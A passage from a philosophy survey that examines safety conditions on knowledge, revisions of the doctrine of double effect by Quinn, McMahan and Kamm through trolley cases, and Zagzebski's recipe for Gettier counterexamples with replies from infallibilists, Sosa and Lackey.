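Bogardus then gave a case in which the danger has not passed. The world's most accurate clock hangs in Smith's office at a cereal factory. It keeps time with a sensor that detects changes in caesium atoms, and a nearby burst of radiation could disable it. Improbably, someone has left a small amount of a radioactive isotope near the clock. The isotope could decay at any moment, and when it does, the clock will freeze at 8:22. Smith always arrives between 8:20 and 8:25 and checks the time then. Today she arrives at 8:22, before the isotope has decayed, and the clock correctly reads 8:22.

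Bogardus judges that Smith knows the time, because she is reading an excellent clock that is working perfectly. He points out that her belief also satisfies many earlier analyses, including Clark's ban on false grounds and Goldman's causal theory. But in many close cases the isotope has already decayed, and Smith arrives a minute earlier or later, sees the same reading and falsely believes that it is 8:22. Her actual belief is therefore not safe.

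McBride disputes the verdict that Smith knows. The simple no-defeater condition probably also implies that she doesn't, because learning about the isotope would give her reason to doubt the clock.

In 2014, Fernando Broncano-Berrocal accepted that Smith knows but denied that her belief is unsafe. Safety theorists already considered only cases in which the person uses the same method, and he argued that a method can depend partly on conditions outside the person. On his view, Smith's method is reading a working clock. In cases where the clock has frozen, she uses a different method, though she can't tell, so those cases don't make her belief unsafe. His account drops Nozick's requirement that people be able to notice a change of method, which Williamson and Pritchard had also rejected.

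The defence also gives the accepted verdict on Russell's stopped clock. Reading a stopped clock is an unreliable method, and anyone who uses it could easily be wrong. Henry's case is harder for the defence, because if Smith's method is to read a working clock, someone could say that Henry's method is to look at a real barn. Henry would then be using a different method whenever he looked at a facade, so his belief would be safe.

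Broncano-Berrocal's defender can reply that a clock is an instrument, so whether it works is part of the method, while a barn is what Henry's eyesight is supposed to detect. The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't fit Williamson's treatment of the glass of water. He counts drinking pure water and drinking poisoned water as different bases for belief, although the difference is in what the belief is about. Williamson can still say that a barn and a facade provide *similar* bases and that pure and poisoned water do not, but support for that claim is hard to find apart from the verdicts on the cases.

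Grundmann reports that Bogardus and Marxen found severe problems with Broncano-Berrocal's rule. He proposes that normal outside conditions, the purpose of a method and the person's intentions help determine which method the person is using. These factors would exclude some artificial descriptions of methods. For example, you might happen to look at a clock during the only minute of the day when it works. You don't gain knowledge by "reading a working clock", because you did not intend to rely on a clock that works only then.

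### Choosing the method to fit the verdict

We have to choose how finely to describe a method. Suppose you see a pencil on a desk and slowly walk backwards until it is a blur. If looking from close up and from far away are the same method, your belief that it is a pencil is unsafe even when you are standing beside the desk. A finer description solves this problem. But if "looking at this clock at 8:22, while it is working and right" counts as a method, no belief formed by that method could be false, and a slightly different description would make the belief formed from Russell's stopped clock safe too.

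A theorist who may choose a new description for each case can therefore accommodate any verdict. If a belief counts as knowledge but seems unsafe, the theorist can define the method more narrowly to exclude the cases of error. If a belief seems safe but does not count as knowledge, the theorist can define the method more broadly, or count more cases as close, to include some errors. Safety would make predictions that could be wrong only if the theorist fixed all of these choices in advance.

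In Skyrms's pyromaniac case, a choice about which cases count as close can even reverse the verdict. The pyromaniac's match lights only because of a freak burst of radiation, and most people say that he did not know it would light. If the match lights by friction in all other close cases, his belief is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests counting only the cases with radiation as close, and concludes that he did know. This removes the problem for the theory only by rejecting the verdict most people give.

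Williamson acknowledges that in some cases one may have to decide about safety "by first deciding whether knowledge obtains". Bogardus concludes that nobody can find a counterexample to Williamson's version, so he leaves it off his list of targets. 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions* describes six decision points that John Hawthorne has identified in Williamson's theory. The choice of method comes up almost at once, for the same reason that Nozick needed it. A person who sees something for herself should not lose knowledge because someone could have lied to her about it.

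Preserving closure requires similar choices. In the red barn case, Henry could not easily have been wrong that there was a red barn, but he could easily have been wrong that there was a barn, so the simplest version of safety gives the same result as sensitivity. Safety can avoid this result if Henry deduces "there is a barn" from "there is a red barn" and the deduction counts as part of his method. Schulz argues in *Finding Closure for Safety* that safety theorists can word the condition so that it preserves closure, but that they then have to decide how to distinguish one deduction from another, as they do with ways of seeing.

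### Pritchard's ability condition

Other cases suggest that safety is too weak. In a case Pritchard used in 2012, a man checks a room's temperature on a broken thermometer that gives random readings. Each time he looks, a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room matches the reading. His belief is safe because he could not easily be wrong, but most people judge that he does not know the temperature.

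Pritchard responded that knowledge is a safe belief that is also, to a significant degree, the product of the person's own cognitive ability. The ability requirement excludes the man with the thermometer, because the helper is responsible for his success. Pritchard kept the safety requirement because Henry sees the barn with good eyesight, so he might count as knowing if ability were the only requirement. Sosa later defended an account of knowledge as success through skill that does not require safety.

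Pritchard's new condition is an addition to safety, so it cannot make knowledge of a belief that safety rules out. If Smith knows what time it is and her belief is unsafe, the atomic clock case refutes the two-part theory just as it refutes safety alone. The amendment handles the thermometer case, but Pritchard still needs a defence based on methods or closeness for the clock case.

### An objection from the structure of similarity

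Dutant and Rosenkranz (2024), in *Safety's coordination problems*, raise an objection that does not depend on how anyone picks out methods. They count a belief as safe when all beliefs similar to it are true. They also assume that if one belief is similar to another, the second is similar to the first.

The argument starts with an inference that obviously gives no one new knowledge. Henry, among the fake barns, believes that a building is a barn and that it has a door. He combines them into "it is a barn with a door", then separates them and concludes that it is a barn. If he didn't know this before, he doesn't know it now. But anyone who knows that something is a barn with a door can come to know that it is a barn by separating the two claims. So Henry can't know the combined claim either. In general, people who believe "p and q" solely because they combined two beliefs know it only if they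 know both parts.

Safety does not guarantee this. Suppose the facades have no doors. Henry could easily have believed falsely that a building was a barn, but not that it was a barn with a door, so only the combined belief is safe. To avoid this result, a safety theorist has to count a false belief that some facade is a barn as similar to Henry's combined belief about the real barn. Dutant and Rosenkranz prove that the rule about joined beliefs holds in general only if any belief similar to one of the starting beliefs follows from beliefs, held in the same case, that are similar to the combined one.

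These links also make the rule too strict. Suppose Anna, in a county without barn facades, sees a barn and doesn't think about its door. She could easily have guessed, wrongly, that the door was locked, and so believed that it was a barn with a locked door. The rule requires her actual belief that there is a barn to be similar to that false belief, and similarity is symmetric, so the false belief is also similar to her actual one. Her actual belief is therefore unsafe, and the mere possibility of a bad guess about a lock prevents her from knowing that she is looking at a barn.

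A theorist could make similarity depend on which beliefs are true, but would again be choosing the close cases to suit the verdict. Dutant and Rosenkranz leave open a different approach, which compares how normal beliefs and their circumstances are instead of how similar they are. This relation holds in only one direction. A deceived person in a tank is in less normal circumstances than you are, so their errors don't count against you.

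### Causal safety

Vandenburgh's *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge* also replaces closeness, and its proposal can be read as a version of the normality-based approach. It starts from a weakness in how ordinary safety handles Chisholm's sheep. If the surrounding land is so hostile that the hidden sheep could hardly have been anywhere else, the belief that there is a sheep in the field counts as safe, even though the observer is looking at something else.

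Vandenburgh represents what happens with an equation:

A = (S and not U′) or U

Here A means that there appears to be a sheep, S that there is one, U that something other than a sheep causes the appearance, and U′ that something prevents a sheep from being visible. U and U′ are possible errors. A belief is causally safe if it is true in every relevant case with the same evidence. A case is relevant if each error that occurs in it either actually occurs or is likely to.

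In Chisholm's example, a disguised dog causes the appearance, so U actually occurs. However hostile the surrounding land is, there is a relevant case in which U occurs and there is no sheep, so the belief is not causally safe. Causal safety improves on similarity because a theorist doesn't have to decide how easily the sheep could have wandered off.

Causal safety needs the word "likely" to exclude Henry, who is looking at a real barn and whose evidence does not actually result from an error. Facades are so common around him that an error is likely, so Vandenburgh denies that he knows. But the same clause seems to exclude Smith, because the isotope is likely to decay at any moment. Anyone who agrees with Bogardus that Smith knows the time will then say that causal safety is too strong. To count Smith as knowing but not Henry, a defender would have to specify how likely an error must be to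 rule out knowledge, and over what period.

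## Repairing double effect, from 1989

Double effect gave the accepted verdicts on Switch, Footbridge and Transplant, so many philosophers wanted to save it despite the hospital gas and Loop cases. But the verdicts on Footbridge and Transplant depend on the agent intending to harm the victim, and an agent can usually deny intending that. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, after the question Foot's cave case raised about how close a harm must be to the agent's aim to count as intended.

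### Civilians who only have to look dead

The standard example compares two pilots. A tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that some civilians nearby will die. A terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. Most people think the terror bomber acts wrongly and the tactical bomber may not be acting wrongly, and double effect explains why. But in 1981 Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber only needs the civilians to look dead until the government surrenders. If they had hidden in deep shelters and come out after the war, his plan would have worked just as well.

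Bennett's argument assumes that people intend as a means only what they think is strictly necessary for their goal. McMahan (1994) explains in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that hardly any goal strictly requires that someone die. The surgeon in Transplant needs the young man's organs and could be delighted if he somehow lived without them. If the surgeon doesn't intend the death, it is a side effect, and double effect requires only a good enough reason for causing it. The same reasoning works for almost any killing, so the principle becomes, in McMahan's words, "limitlessly permissive".

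The obvious reply is that the bomber makes the civilians look dead by killing them, so killing them is his means. *Terror, Targeting and Double Effect* defends this reply and points out that the bomber could have used holograms or mind-altering drugs instead. *Plans and their Accomplishment* accepts the reply for Bennett's bomber but not for more sophisticated cases.

McMahan objects that the reply also condemns some killing in self-defence. Suppose a woman can stop a murderous attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at him from close range. Followers of Aquinas say that she intends to stop him and merely foresees that he will die. But if the bomber makes people look dead by killing them, then she stops her attacker by killing him, and double effect would forbid the kind of act that Aquinas used it to defend.

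The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reports that no clear resolution of the problem has emerged. It also describes Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. If so, we can't safely judge whether an act was wrong by our sense of what the agent intended, because our disapproval of the act may have shaped that sense.

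### Quinn's revision

Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, revised the principle to distinguish between direct and indirect agency. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement is useful, and they come to harm as a result, whether or not the agent intends the harm. Other ways of causing harm are indirect agency, which needs less justification for the same amount of harm.

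The terror bomber may not intend any deaths, but he does intend his bombs to hit the civilians, so he harms them by direct agency. So do the surgeon, who intends to cut the young man open, and the man on the footbridge, who intends the trolley to hit the person he pushes. The tactical bomber and the bystander at the switch gain nothing from their victims' involvement. Quinn thought direct agency was harder to justify because the agent presumes that the victim is available for his purposes.

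Quinn chose the word "involve" partly because of a case attributed to David Lewis. Enemy leaders are watching a city from a distance, and will believe it has been destroyed as soon as they see bombs explode above it, an instant before the blast reaches anyone. The bomber doesn't need to physically affect the civilians, but he does need the bombs to explode over them, which Quinn counted as involving them. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, changed the case so that an optical illusion convinces the leaders. The plane produces the illusion when it begins an automatic bombing run that nobody can stop. This bomber doesn't need to involve the civilians, so what he does is easier to justify under Quinn's principle, although it seems just as bad.

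In another of their cases, someone sends Mary into a library to save some valuable books from a bomb that she knows nothing about. In the first version, the person asks her to carry the bomb away from the books, and it kills her when she does. In the second version, the person asks her to put the books into a steel case, and knows that the bomb will probably kill her while she is there. Mary forgets her instructions, carries the bomb away instead and dies. The first version is direct agency, but the second is indirect because what the person intended Mary to do never happened and so did not contribute to her death. On Quinn's principle, Mary's mistake makes it easier to justify sending her.

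Quinn's distinction can also make the principle too strong. In one of McMahan's cases, a man asks his wealthy uncle to run out in the rain and close his car windows, and the uncle is killed by lightning, a one-in-a-million chance. The nephew deliberately involved his uncle in something useful, and the uncle died as a result. Summoning people for jury duty also involves them in something useful and harms them by restricting their freedom. Quinn had seen this kind of problem and limited his principle to acts that would violate the victim's rights whatever the agent intended, which excludes both cases.

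Quinn added the limit because his principle was too strong, but McMahan showed that it makes the principle too weak. Suppose the nephew sends his uncle out *hoping* that lightning will strike him, because he wants to inherit the uncle's money. He makes the same request, which still violates no right, so the principle does not rule it out. McMahan also describes a passer-by who could save an accident victim by giving first aid, at a 1 in 10,000 risk of catching a fatal disease. He thinks it is permissible for her to refuse because of the risk, but much worse to refuse so that two of her friends can have the victim's organs. If the victim has no right to her help, Quinn's principle does not distinguish between the two refusals.

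In McMahan's own version, the special objection applies when an agent intends an effect on someone and at least one of the following is true:

1. the effect is itself bad for that person,
2. the agent believes that it is bad for them under another description, or
3. the agent believes that it is enough to cause them serious harm or a high probability of it.

This condemns the nephew who hopes for lightning but not the one who just wants his windows closed. It still condemns the jury summons, so McMahan added "nullifiers", which cancel the objection. He mentions the person's consent, their guilt, and their duty to do what the agent intends, as with jury service. These are reasonable, but he doesn't claim that the list is complete, and a critic can't easily refute a principle if its defender can add a nullifier for each new case.

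Neither version explains why the bystander may turn the trolley in Loop. The plan works only if the trolley hits the man, so turning it is direct agency. Liao notes that Quinn doesn't forbid direct agency but requires a greater benefit to justify it, so the principle might still permit turning the trolley. But pushing the man off the footbridge would also save five people and kill one. If that benefit is enough in Loop, something else must explain why it is not enough in Footbridge.

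### Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm

Frances Kamm began with the hospital gas case rather than the agent's intentions. Making the gas and turning the trolley in Switch would each save five people and kill one as a side effect, yet only turning the trolley seems permissible. She thought the difference lay in how each act relates to the good it achieves. The gas would *cause* the five patients to recover. In Switch, if nothing else threatens the five, the trolley's moving away from them *is* their becoming safe. Kamm calls their safety the "noncausal flip side" of the trolley's moving away.

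Kamm (2013) gives a rough version of her Principle of Permissible Harm in *How Was the Trolley Turned?*, the second of two lectures. A "mere means" is something that only causes the greater good.

- An act may cause a lesser harm if the harm results from the greater good, from a component of that good, or from a means that has either of these as its flip side.
- An act may not cause the harm directly by a mere means.
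- An act may not use a mere means to cause a harm that is itself a mere means to the good.

The first clause permits turning the trolley in Switch, the second forbids making the gas, and the third forbids pushing the man in Footbridge. The principle also permits turning the lazy Susan, which Thomson's 1985 principle forbade. Moving the five out of the trolley's path is what makes them safe, so any harm their movement does comes from the good itself.

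Loop is harder, because the five survive only if the trolley hits the man. Kamm answers that turning the trolley frees the five from every threat they faced before anyone acted. The bystander then creates a new danger, that the trolley will come round the loop. Apart from that danger, the five are already safe, a state Kamm calls the "structural equivalent" of the greater good. Turning the trolley produces this state and also sends the trolley into the man, whose body then keeps the five safe. She concludes that the principle might permit turning the trolley but would not permit giving it an extra push just to make it hit him.

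Kamm contrasts Loop with a case in which a deadly tractor is also heading for the five. If someone turns the trolley, it will hit a man, which will stop the tractor. The five already faced the tractor before anyone acted, so turning the trolley does not free them from all the existing threats, and the principle forbids it.

Kamm then gives a counterexample to her own principle. In a second tractor case, the trolley still kills the man on the side track, but it stops the tractor by pressing a switch as it turns away, so his death does nothing to save the five. It seems permissible to turn the trolley, but the five still face the tractor when the trolley turns away, so the principle forbids turning it here too. Kamm says the principle is too strong because it generalises from too few cases. She had warned her audience that proposals and counterexamples usually go "on and on" in this way.

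### The Doctrine of Triple Effect

In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), Kamm also defended a different way to permit turning the trolley in Loop. Her Doctrine of Triple Effect adds a third category to intended and merely foreseen effects, namely effects *because of* which an agent acts without acting *in order to* produce them.

Suppose you want to give a party to have fun, but you wouldn't give it if you had to clean up alone. You expect your guests to feel indebted and help. You then give the party because they will feel indebted, but you don't give it in order to make them feel that way. According to Kamm, the bystander in Loop is in a similar position. He turns the trolley in order to stop it from hitting the five from the front. This creates the danger that it will hit them from behind, and he goes ahead because the man's body will prevent that. But someone who pushes a man off the footbridge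 does so in order to make the trolley hit him.

By a common test, people intend an effect if they would not have acted without it. The bystander would not turn the trolley if it were going to miss the man, so by this test he intends the trolley to hit the man. Kamm rejects the test because it would also imply that you intend to make your guests feel indebted. Her own tests include whether the agent looks for ways to produce the effect and whether he would try another if the first failed. The bystander need not do either. He could even turn the trolley and then, without inconsistency, try to pull the man off the track.

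Liao objects that these tests fail in clear cases. At a party, your mortal enemy asks you to pass a tray. He doesn't know that it contains nuts to which he has a deadly allergy, but you do, and you pass it to him. You intend to kill him, even though you weren't looking for a way to do it and won't try again if he decides not to eat any.

Liao also doubts that the bystander's aim is to stop the trolley from hitting the five *from the front*, because being hit from behind would be just as deadly and could happen sooner. It is more natural to say that he wants to stop the trolley from hitting them at all, and that hitting the man is his means. Otsuka (2008) similarly argues in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem* that, if we ignore the fact that the man will stop the trolley, turning it in Loop does not even reduce the threat to the five.

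In a blog post, Alexander Pruss (2022) gives a variant of the party that may help Kamm. Sam gives a party because his friends will feel so indebted that they won't make a mess. Their sense of debt prevents the mess, much as the man in Loop prevents the trolley from reaching the five from behind. The variant makes it more plausible that people can act because of an effect without intending it, but it doesn't explain why the bystander would care which direction the trolley came from.

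Even if Kamm is right about the bystander's intentions, Liao questions whether they matter morally. Suppose you invite a wealthy friend to an expensive restaurant because he will insist on paying. You want to enjoy his company and are not inviting him in order to make him pay, but you still seem to be taking advantage of him.

Otsuka considers cases between Loop and Footbridge. In one, which he credits to Derek Parfit, nobody is on the looping track at first. The turned trolley hits a lever that drops a person from a bridge into its path, and that person's body stops it. According to Parfit, Kamm agreed in conversation that turning the trolley here is permissible. In a case of John Martin Fischer's, a ramp sends the vehicle upward, and Otsuka agrees with Fischer that it can't matter morally whether the vehicle goes up or to the right. Otsuka doubts that anyone can explain why the looping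 cases are permissible if Footbridge is not.

### The Doctrine of Productive Purity

Kamm's third proposal, the Doctrine of Productive Purity, is also in *Intricate Ethics* and replaces the other two, according to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The doctrine's first clause implies that a greater good can't justify a harm needed to produce it, if nothing else at least initially justifies that harm. But a good can justify a harm that its own components cause, even if the harm is needed to keep the good in place. The doctrine depends on what causes what, so we don't have to know what the bystander was thinking.

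| | Switch | Footbridge | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Indirect agency, because the man's presence is no use | Direct agency | Direct agency |
| Permissible Harm | May turn, because the trolley's moving away is the five's safety | May not push, because the push and the harm are mere means | May turn, because the turn that frees the five also causes the harm |
| Triple Effect | May turn, because the harm is only foreseen | May not push, because he pushes in order that the trolley hits the man | May turn, because he acts because of the harm and not in order to cause it |
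| Productive Purity | May turn, because the harm results from the good | May not push, because the harm produces the good | May turn, because the harm only sustains the good |

### Whose verdicts count

Norcross (2008), in *Off Her Trolley?*, called this way of building a theory "Ptolemaic", after the astronomer who added circles to his model of the heavens to fit what people saw. Kamm advises philosophers to study their own judgements about cases in depth instead of surveying everyone's. Norcross tried Kamm's cases on students, colleagues, friends and family, and found nobody who shared certain verdicts that her argument needs.

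In one case, a bystander has already turned a trolley away from five people towards three, and can now turn it again towards one. Everyone Norcross asked thought this was permissible. Kamm thinks it is not, because no single redirection could originally have sent the trolley towards the one person. Norcross replies that if the two switches were close together, someone could connect the levers and redirect the trolley with a single pull. Whether it was permissible to kill the one person could then depend on whether anyone had tied the levers together.

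In her 2013 lectures, Kamm answers the complaint that her cases are artificial by saying that philosophers construct them "like scientific experiments", so that one theory permits an act that another forbids. Her two tractor cases, for example, are almost identical except for what stops the tractor, which makes it easier to see whether that matters. But scientists also expect other people to get the same result from an experiment. In an online survey by Marc Hauser that Otsuka cites, about 90 per cent of respondents would permit turning the trolley in Switch, and about 90 per cent would forbid shoving the man in Footbridge. They divided roughly evenly over a case modelled on Loop, and Kamm developed triple effect largely to explain her own verdict on Loop.

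That makes it easier to defend double effect without amending it. Kaufman (2016) does so in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Trolley Problem*, although he acknowledges that moral philosophers widely take Loop to have refuted it. Moschella (2023) also defends double effect, in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*. One can defend a simple ban on harming people as a means by saying that the bystander may not turn the trolley in Loop, as Norcross reports Henry Richardson did. Kleingeld's *Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem* offers an account of using people merely as means that is supposed to separate Switch from Footbridge without failing in Loop. It does not settle whether turning the trolley is permissible in either Switch or Loop.

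Norcross also has a counterexample to the simple ban. A general can save many people from a meteor only by launching a missile, but one of the two scientists in the locked launch room is dead and the other is unconscious. If the general throws in a grenade, the blast will push the dead man's body onto the launch button and kill the unconscious man. The unconscious man's death is a side effect, so the ban permits it. Now suppose the room has a safety device that prevents a launch while anyone inside is alive. The man's death becomes a means of saving the others, so the ban forbids throwing the grenade. Norcross finds it absurd that the device should affect whether the general may throw it.

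### Explanation and prediction

Some attempts to justify double effect only restate it. Reibetanz (1998) argues in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect* that we can't explain why it is wrong to harm someone as a means by saying that it is wrong to use people, because using people is treating them as means. Quinn explains more by pointing out that the terror bomber gains from having civilians in the city and the tactical bomber doesn't, which gives the terror bomber's victims an extra reason to complain. But this doesn't explain Quinn's limit to violations of rights, which he added to avoid unwelcome results.

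Kamm suggests that her principles reflect the difference between substituting one person for others as the victim and subordinating that person to them. On her account, to subordinate someone is to put them in a position defined by their usefulness to others. Norcross objects that in Switch, too, only the good of the five justifies killing the man. Kamm can reply that his *death* is useful to the five in Footbridge but not in Switch. But in Loop the man's death, or at least his being hit, is useful too. To permit turning the trolley there, she needs the further distinction between producing a good and sustaining it, and the main support for that distinction is the verdicts it is meant to explain.

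A principle gains support if it gives the accepted verdict on a case devised later. Parfit's lever case might count as a success, since Kamm's reasoning about Loop permits turning the trolley there and she accepted that result. But the verdict is her own, and Otsuka's readers may find the case too similar to Footbridge to agree with her.

Norcross offers a harder test, in which a trolley is heading for five people and a very large man is about to cross the track in front of it. At its present speed the trolley will miss him, but someone can make it go faster, so that it hits him and stops. If being hit from the front and being hit from behind are different threats, then perhaps being hit at one speed and being hit at another are too. Speeding up the trolley would then free the five from the original threat, and the man's body would protect them from the new one, as in Loop. Norcross suspects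 that most people who oppose pushing a man off the footbridge would also object to speeding up the trolley. Kamm could say that direction matters and speed doesn't, but she would then need a reason for counting threats that way, just as safety theorists need a reason for describing a method one way rather than another.

She has a better answer to another of Norcross's cases, in which a turned trolley will cut off a man's unusually large head, and the head will roll downhill and stop a tractor heading for the five. Norcross says that if this is wrong but turning the trolley in Switch is not, then beheading someone is all right only if it does no good. But the tractor makes a difference, because the five survive only if the man's head stops it. Without the tractor, turning the trolley would be enough to save them.

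Nye (2014), in *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, tests the idea of a flip side more directly. In one case, pulling a switch removes a piece of track from in front of a trolley that would kill five children. That trolley swerves away harmlessly, but the same piece of track now leads a second trolley to another child. In the next case, pressing a button removes the first piece of track and moves a different piece into place for the second trolley. As Nye interprets Kamm, the difference matters because the movement that saves the five also endangers the one in the first case, while these are separate effects of pressing the button in the second. Nye thinks it would be absurd for someone about to save the five to change their mind on learning that a different piece of track would lead the second trolley to the child.

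## A recipe for counterexamples and ways to escape it, from 1994

After thirty years of counterexamples to definitions of knowledge, Zagzebski argued in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (1994) that a whole class of definitions had to fail, including ones nobody had yet proposed. She noticed that in the known cases, good luck cancels out bad luck. Smith is unlucky that his evidence about Jones's Ford is misleading, and lucky that Brown is in Barcelona. Anyone who understands this pattern can construct new cases as needed.

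### The recipe

Suppose someone analyses knowledge as true belief plus a condition W, which can be justification, reliability or a long list of clauses. If W does not guarantee truth, a critic can proceed in two steps:

1. Describe a belief that meets W as fully as knowledge requires, but is false through bad luck.
2. Change the case so that a separate piece of luck makes the belief true, and leave everything relevant to W as it was.

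The belief is now true and meets W, so the analysis counts it as knowledge. But it is true only by luck, and most people will judge that the person does not know, so the analysis is too weak.

Zagzebski's first new example targeted the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's 1993 theory of "warrant", his word for whatever turns true belief into knowledge. In this theory, a belief has warrant if the person's faculties are working properly, in a suitable environment, according to a good design aimed at truth. In the example, Mary has good but imperfect eyesight. She can recognise her husband in his usual chair from fifteen feet away in dim light, and she is almost always right. One evening she mistakes the man in the chair for her husband, when he is actually her husband's brother, who she has strong reason to think is in Australia. Nobody is trying to fool her and her eyes are working as well as usual,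 so her false belief that her husband is in the living room has as much warrant as her true ones. If her husband is also in the room, on the other side where she hasn't seen him, her belief is true and has the same warrant, but she does not know that he is there.

If Plantinga said that Mary's belief lacks enough warrant because she was a little careless, he would also have to deny that she knows where her husband is on other evenings, when she is just as careless. Church says in *50 Years of Gettier* (2015) that Plantinga conceded that such cases refuted his conditions. In 1996 Plantinga added that the person's immediate circumstances must be favourable, meaning roughly that the same use of the same faculties would produce a true belief in all close cases. This brought his theory close to safety theories of knowledge. Church argues that this amendment and another in 2000 both failed.

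Zagzebski also applied the recipe to the idea that knowledge is undefeated belief. In her example, Dr Jones believes that her patient has virus X because he has all the symptoms, his antibody levels are very high, and no other known virus fits. In fact, an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection because of a quirk of his biochemistry. Her belief is false, although she hasn't relied on any falsehood in her reasoning and has no access to significant evidence against it. Now suppose that the patient has also caught virus X, but too recently for it to have affected his symptoms or antibodies. Dr Jones's belief is now true, but she still doesn't know that he has virus X.

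This case refutes only weaker versions of the no-defeater condition. The simple version counts every undermining truth as a defeater, including the fact that an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, so under it Dr Jones does not know. It also blocks the recipe's first step, because no false belief can meet the condition when the belief's falsity is itself a truth that would undermine the justification. The simple version therefore escapes the recipe, but Mrs Grabit's story about her son had already shown that it was too strong.

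### What the argument assumes

The argument has three premises:

1. Some possible belief meets W and is false.
2. In at least one such case, a further piece of luck could make the belief true while W remains met.
3. Someone whose belief is true through that kind of luck does not know.

The third is a verdict that a philosopher could reject. Zagzebski imagines someone who thinks that even the best methods usually lead to error, at least in metaphysics. If the system of Plato, Spinoza, Kant or Hegel turned out to be true, this person might say that its author knew it, even if he was right by luck. Few people would say that Mary's belief is knowledge.

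The recipe also assumes that W can stay fixed while the truth of the belief changes. This does not follow from the premise that some false beliefs meet W. Let W be the condition "if p is true, the fact that p helps to cause the belief". Any false belief meets W, because W requires nothing when p is false. But once Mary's husband is in the room, W requires that his being there help to cause her belief, and it doesn't. Her belief stops meeting W when it becomes true, so the second step fails.

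*Infallibilism and Gettier's Legacy* (Howard-Snyder, Howard-Snyder and Feit, 2003) examines a premise of this kind, that if a warranted belief can be false, its warrant can be transferred to a belief that is true by accident. It also examines two related premises, including that the Gettier problem has no solution if warranted beliefs can be false. It concludes that each of the three is false or no more plausible than its denial. Zagzebski's examples are convincing against Plantinga's original conditions, because where the husband is sitting doesn't affect how well Mary's eyes work. For other conditions, a critic has to show that W stays fixed.

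### Making the condition guarantee truth

The recipe can be used to argue for infallibilism, the view that no false belief can have warrant. If warrant is by definition whatever turns true belief into knowledge, "knowledge is true belief with warrant" can have no counterexamples, so one of the recipe's premises must be false when W is warrant. Someone who accepts the other two premises must reject the premise that a false belief can have W, and so accept infallibilism. Trenton Merricks argues in *Warrant entails Truth* that denying infallibilism leads either to a contradiction or to claims much less plausible than infallibilism itself.

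The usual objection to infallibilism is that it leaves people with very little knowledge. Even on an ordinary evening, Mary's eyesight doesn't guarantee that the man in the chair is her husband. If warrant requires such a guarantee, she doesn't know who he is, and no one can know who a person is by seeing them across a room. Church thinks analyses of knowledge are therefore either open to Gettier cases or committed to radical scepticism.

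But scepticism follows only if warrant has to come from something that is the same whether Mary is right or wrong, such as the quality of her eyesight. Goldman's causal condition guarantees truth, because it requires a belief to be caused by the fact that makes it true. Mary's belief meets the condition on ordinary evenings, when her husband's presence causes it, but not when she is looking at his brother. The condition therefore escapes the recipe without requiring better eyesight. But the fake barns are a counterexample to it, so an analysis can escape the recipe and still be wrong.

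A more direct way to guarantee truth is to add the clause "and the belief is not true merely by luck". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces an early analysis of this kind to Peter Unger in 1968. But it is hard to say which kind of luck matters. Someone who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and reads it is lucky to have the true beliefs they get from it, but they still have knowledge. If we can identify the harmful kind of luck only as the kind that prevents knowledge, the analysis is circular.

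### Success through skill

Ernest Sosa's later theory tries to describe the missing connection without mentioning luck. He compares a believer to an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it is skilful, and apt if it hits because of the archer's skill. Suppose a gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second gust blows it back on target. The shot is accurate and adroit, but not apt. For Sosa, knowledge is apt belief. Smith reasons skilfully about the Ford and Barcelona, but his belief is true because Brown is in Barcelona, so he does not know it.

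A false belief can't be true because of skill, so the recipe fails at its first step. Unlike a bare ban on luck, success through skill also makes sense outside the theory of knowledge. The fake barns are a harder test, because Henry's skill seems to explain why he is right. A supporter of Sosa's theory can say that Henry lacks the ability to recognise barns in that county, or that he has the ability but luck explains his success. Sosa himself accepts the counterintuitive result that Henry knows, but adds that Henry lacks a further, more valuable state that Sosa calls reflective knowledge.

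Lackey (2008), in *Knowledge and credit*, argues that the theory is also too strong. In her example, Morris has just arrived at the train station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by, who has lived in Chicago all her life, correctly tells him that it is two blocks east. Morris seems to know where the tower is, but his belief is true because she knows the city, and that has little to do with his own skill. The case is also a problem for Greco (2004), who holds in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief* that when we say people know something, we give them credit for getting it right.

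Lackey argues that a driver among fake barns contributes more to her own true belief than Morris does to his, so any standard for credit strict enough to exclude the driver also excludes Morris.

Wayne Riggs replied that Morris doesn't know, because believing a random stranger is terrible practice. Lackey answers that Morris is not completely uncritical, since he would not have believed someone who was obviously drunk or who said the tower was in France. If knowledge required him to tell honest, competent strangers from the rest, people would lose much of what they seem to know. You couldn't know the name of the woman next to you on a plane just because she told you, and a new physics student could learn nothing from a teacher whose reliability he couldn't judge.

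Sosa answers that partial credit is enough. A quarterback deserves some credit for a touchdown pass, though his teammates do too. Since Sosa accepts that Henry knows, the comparison with the barns doesn't trouble him. Lackey therefore looks for cases where the believer deserves partial credit but Sosa would deny knowledge. Nolan sees what look like two sheep in a field and believes there are two. One is a goat that the farmer has dressed up for Halloween, but there is a second sheep behind a rock. Nolan deserves credit for the sheep he saw, but he doesn't know there are two.

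A defender can say that Nolan deserves full credit for part of the truth, whereas Morris deserves part of the credit for the whole truth. Lackey doubts that this distinction is clear, and offers a case where she thinks it would not help. Isabella is working on a long proof. One night her roommate secretly removes a negation sign from it, and the next night adds one somewhere else. The two changes happen to cancel out, so Isabella reaches a true conclusion. She deserves partial credit for it, but does not know that it is true.

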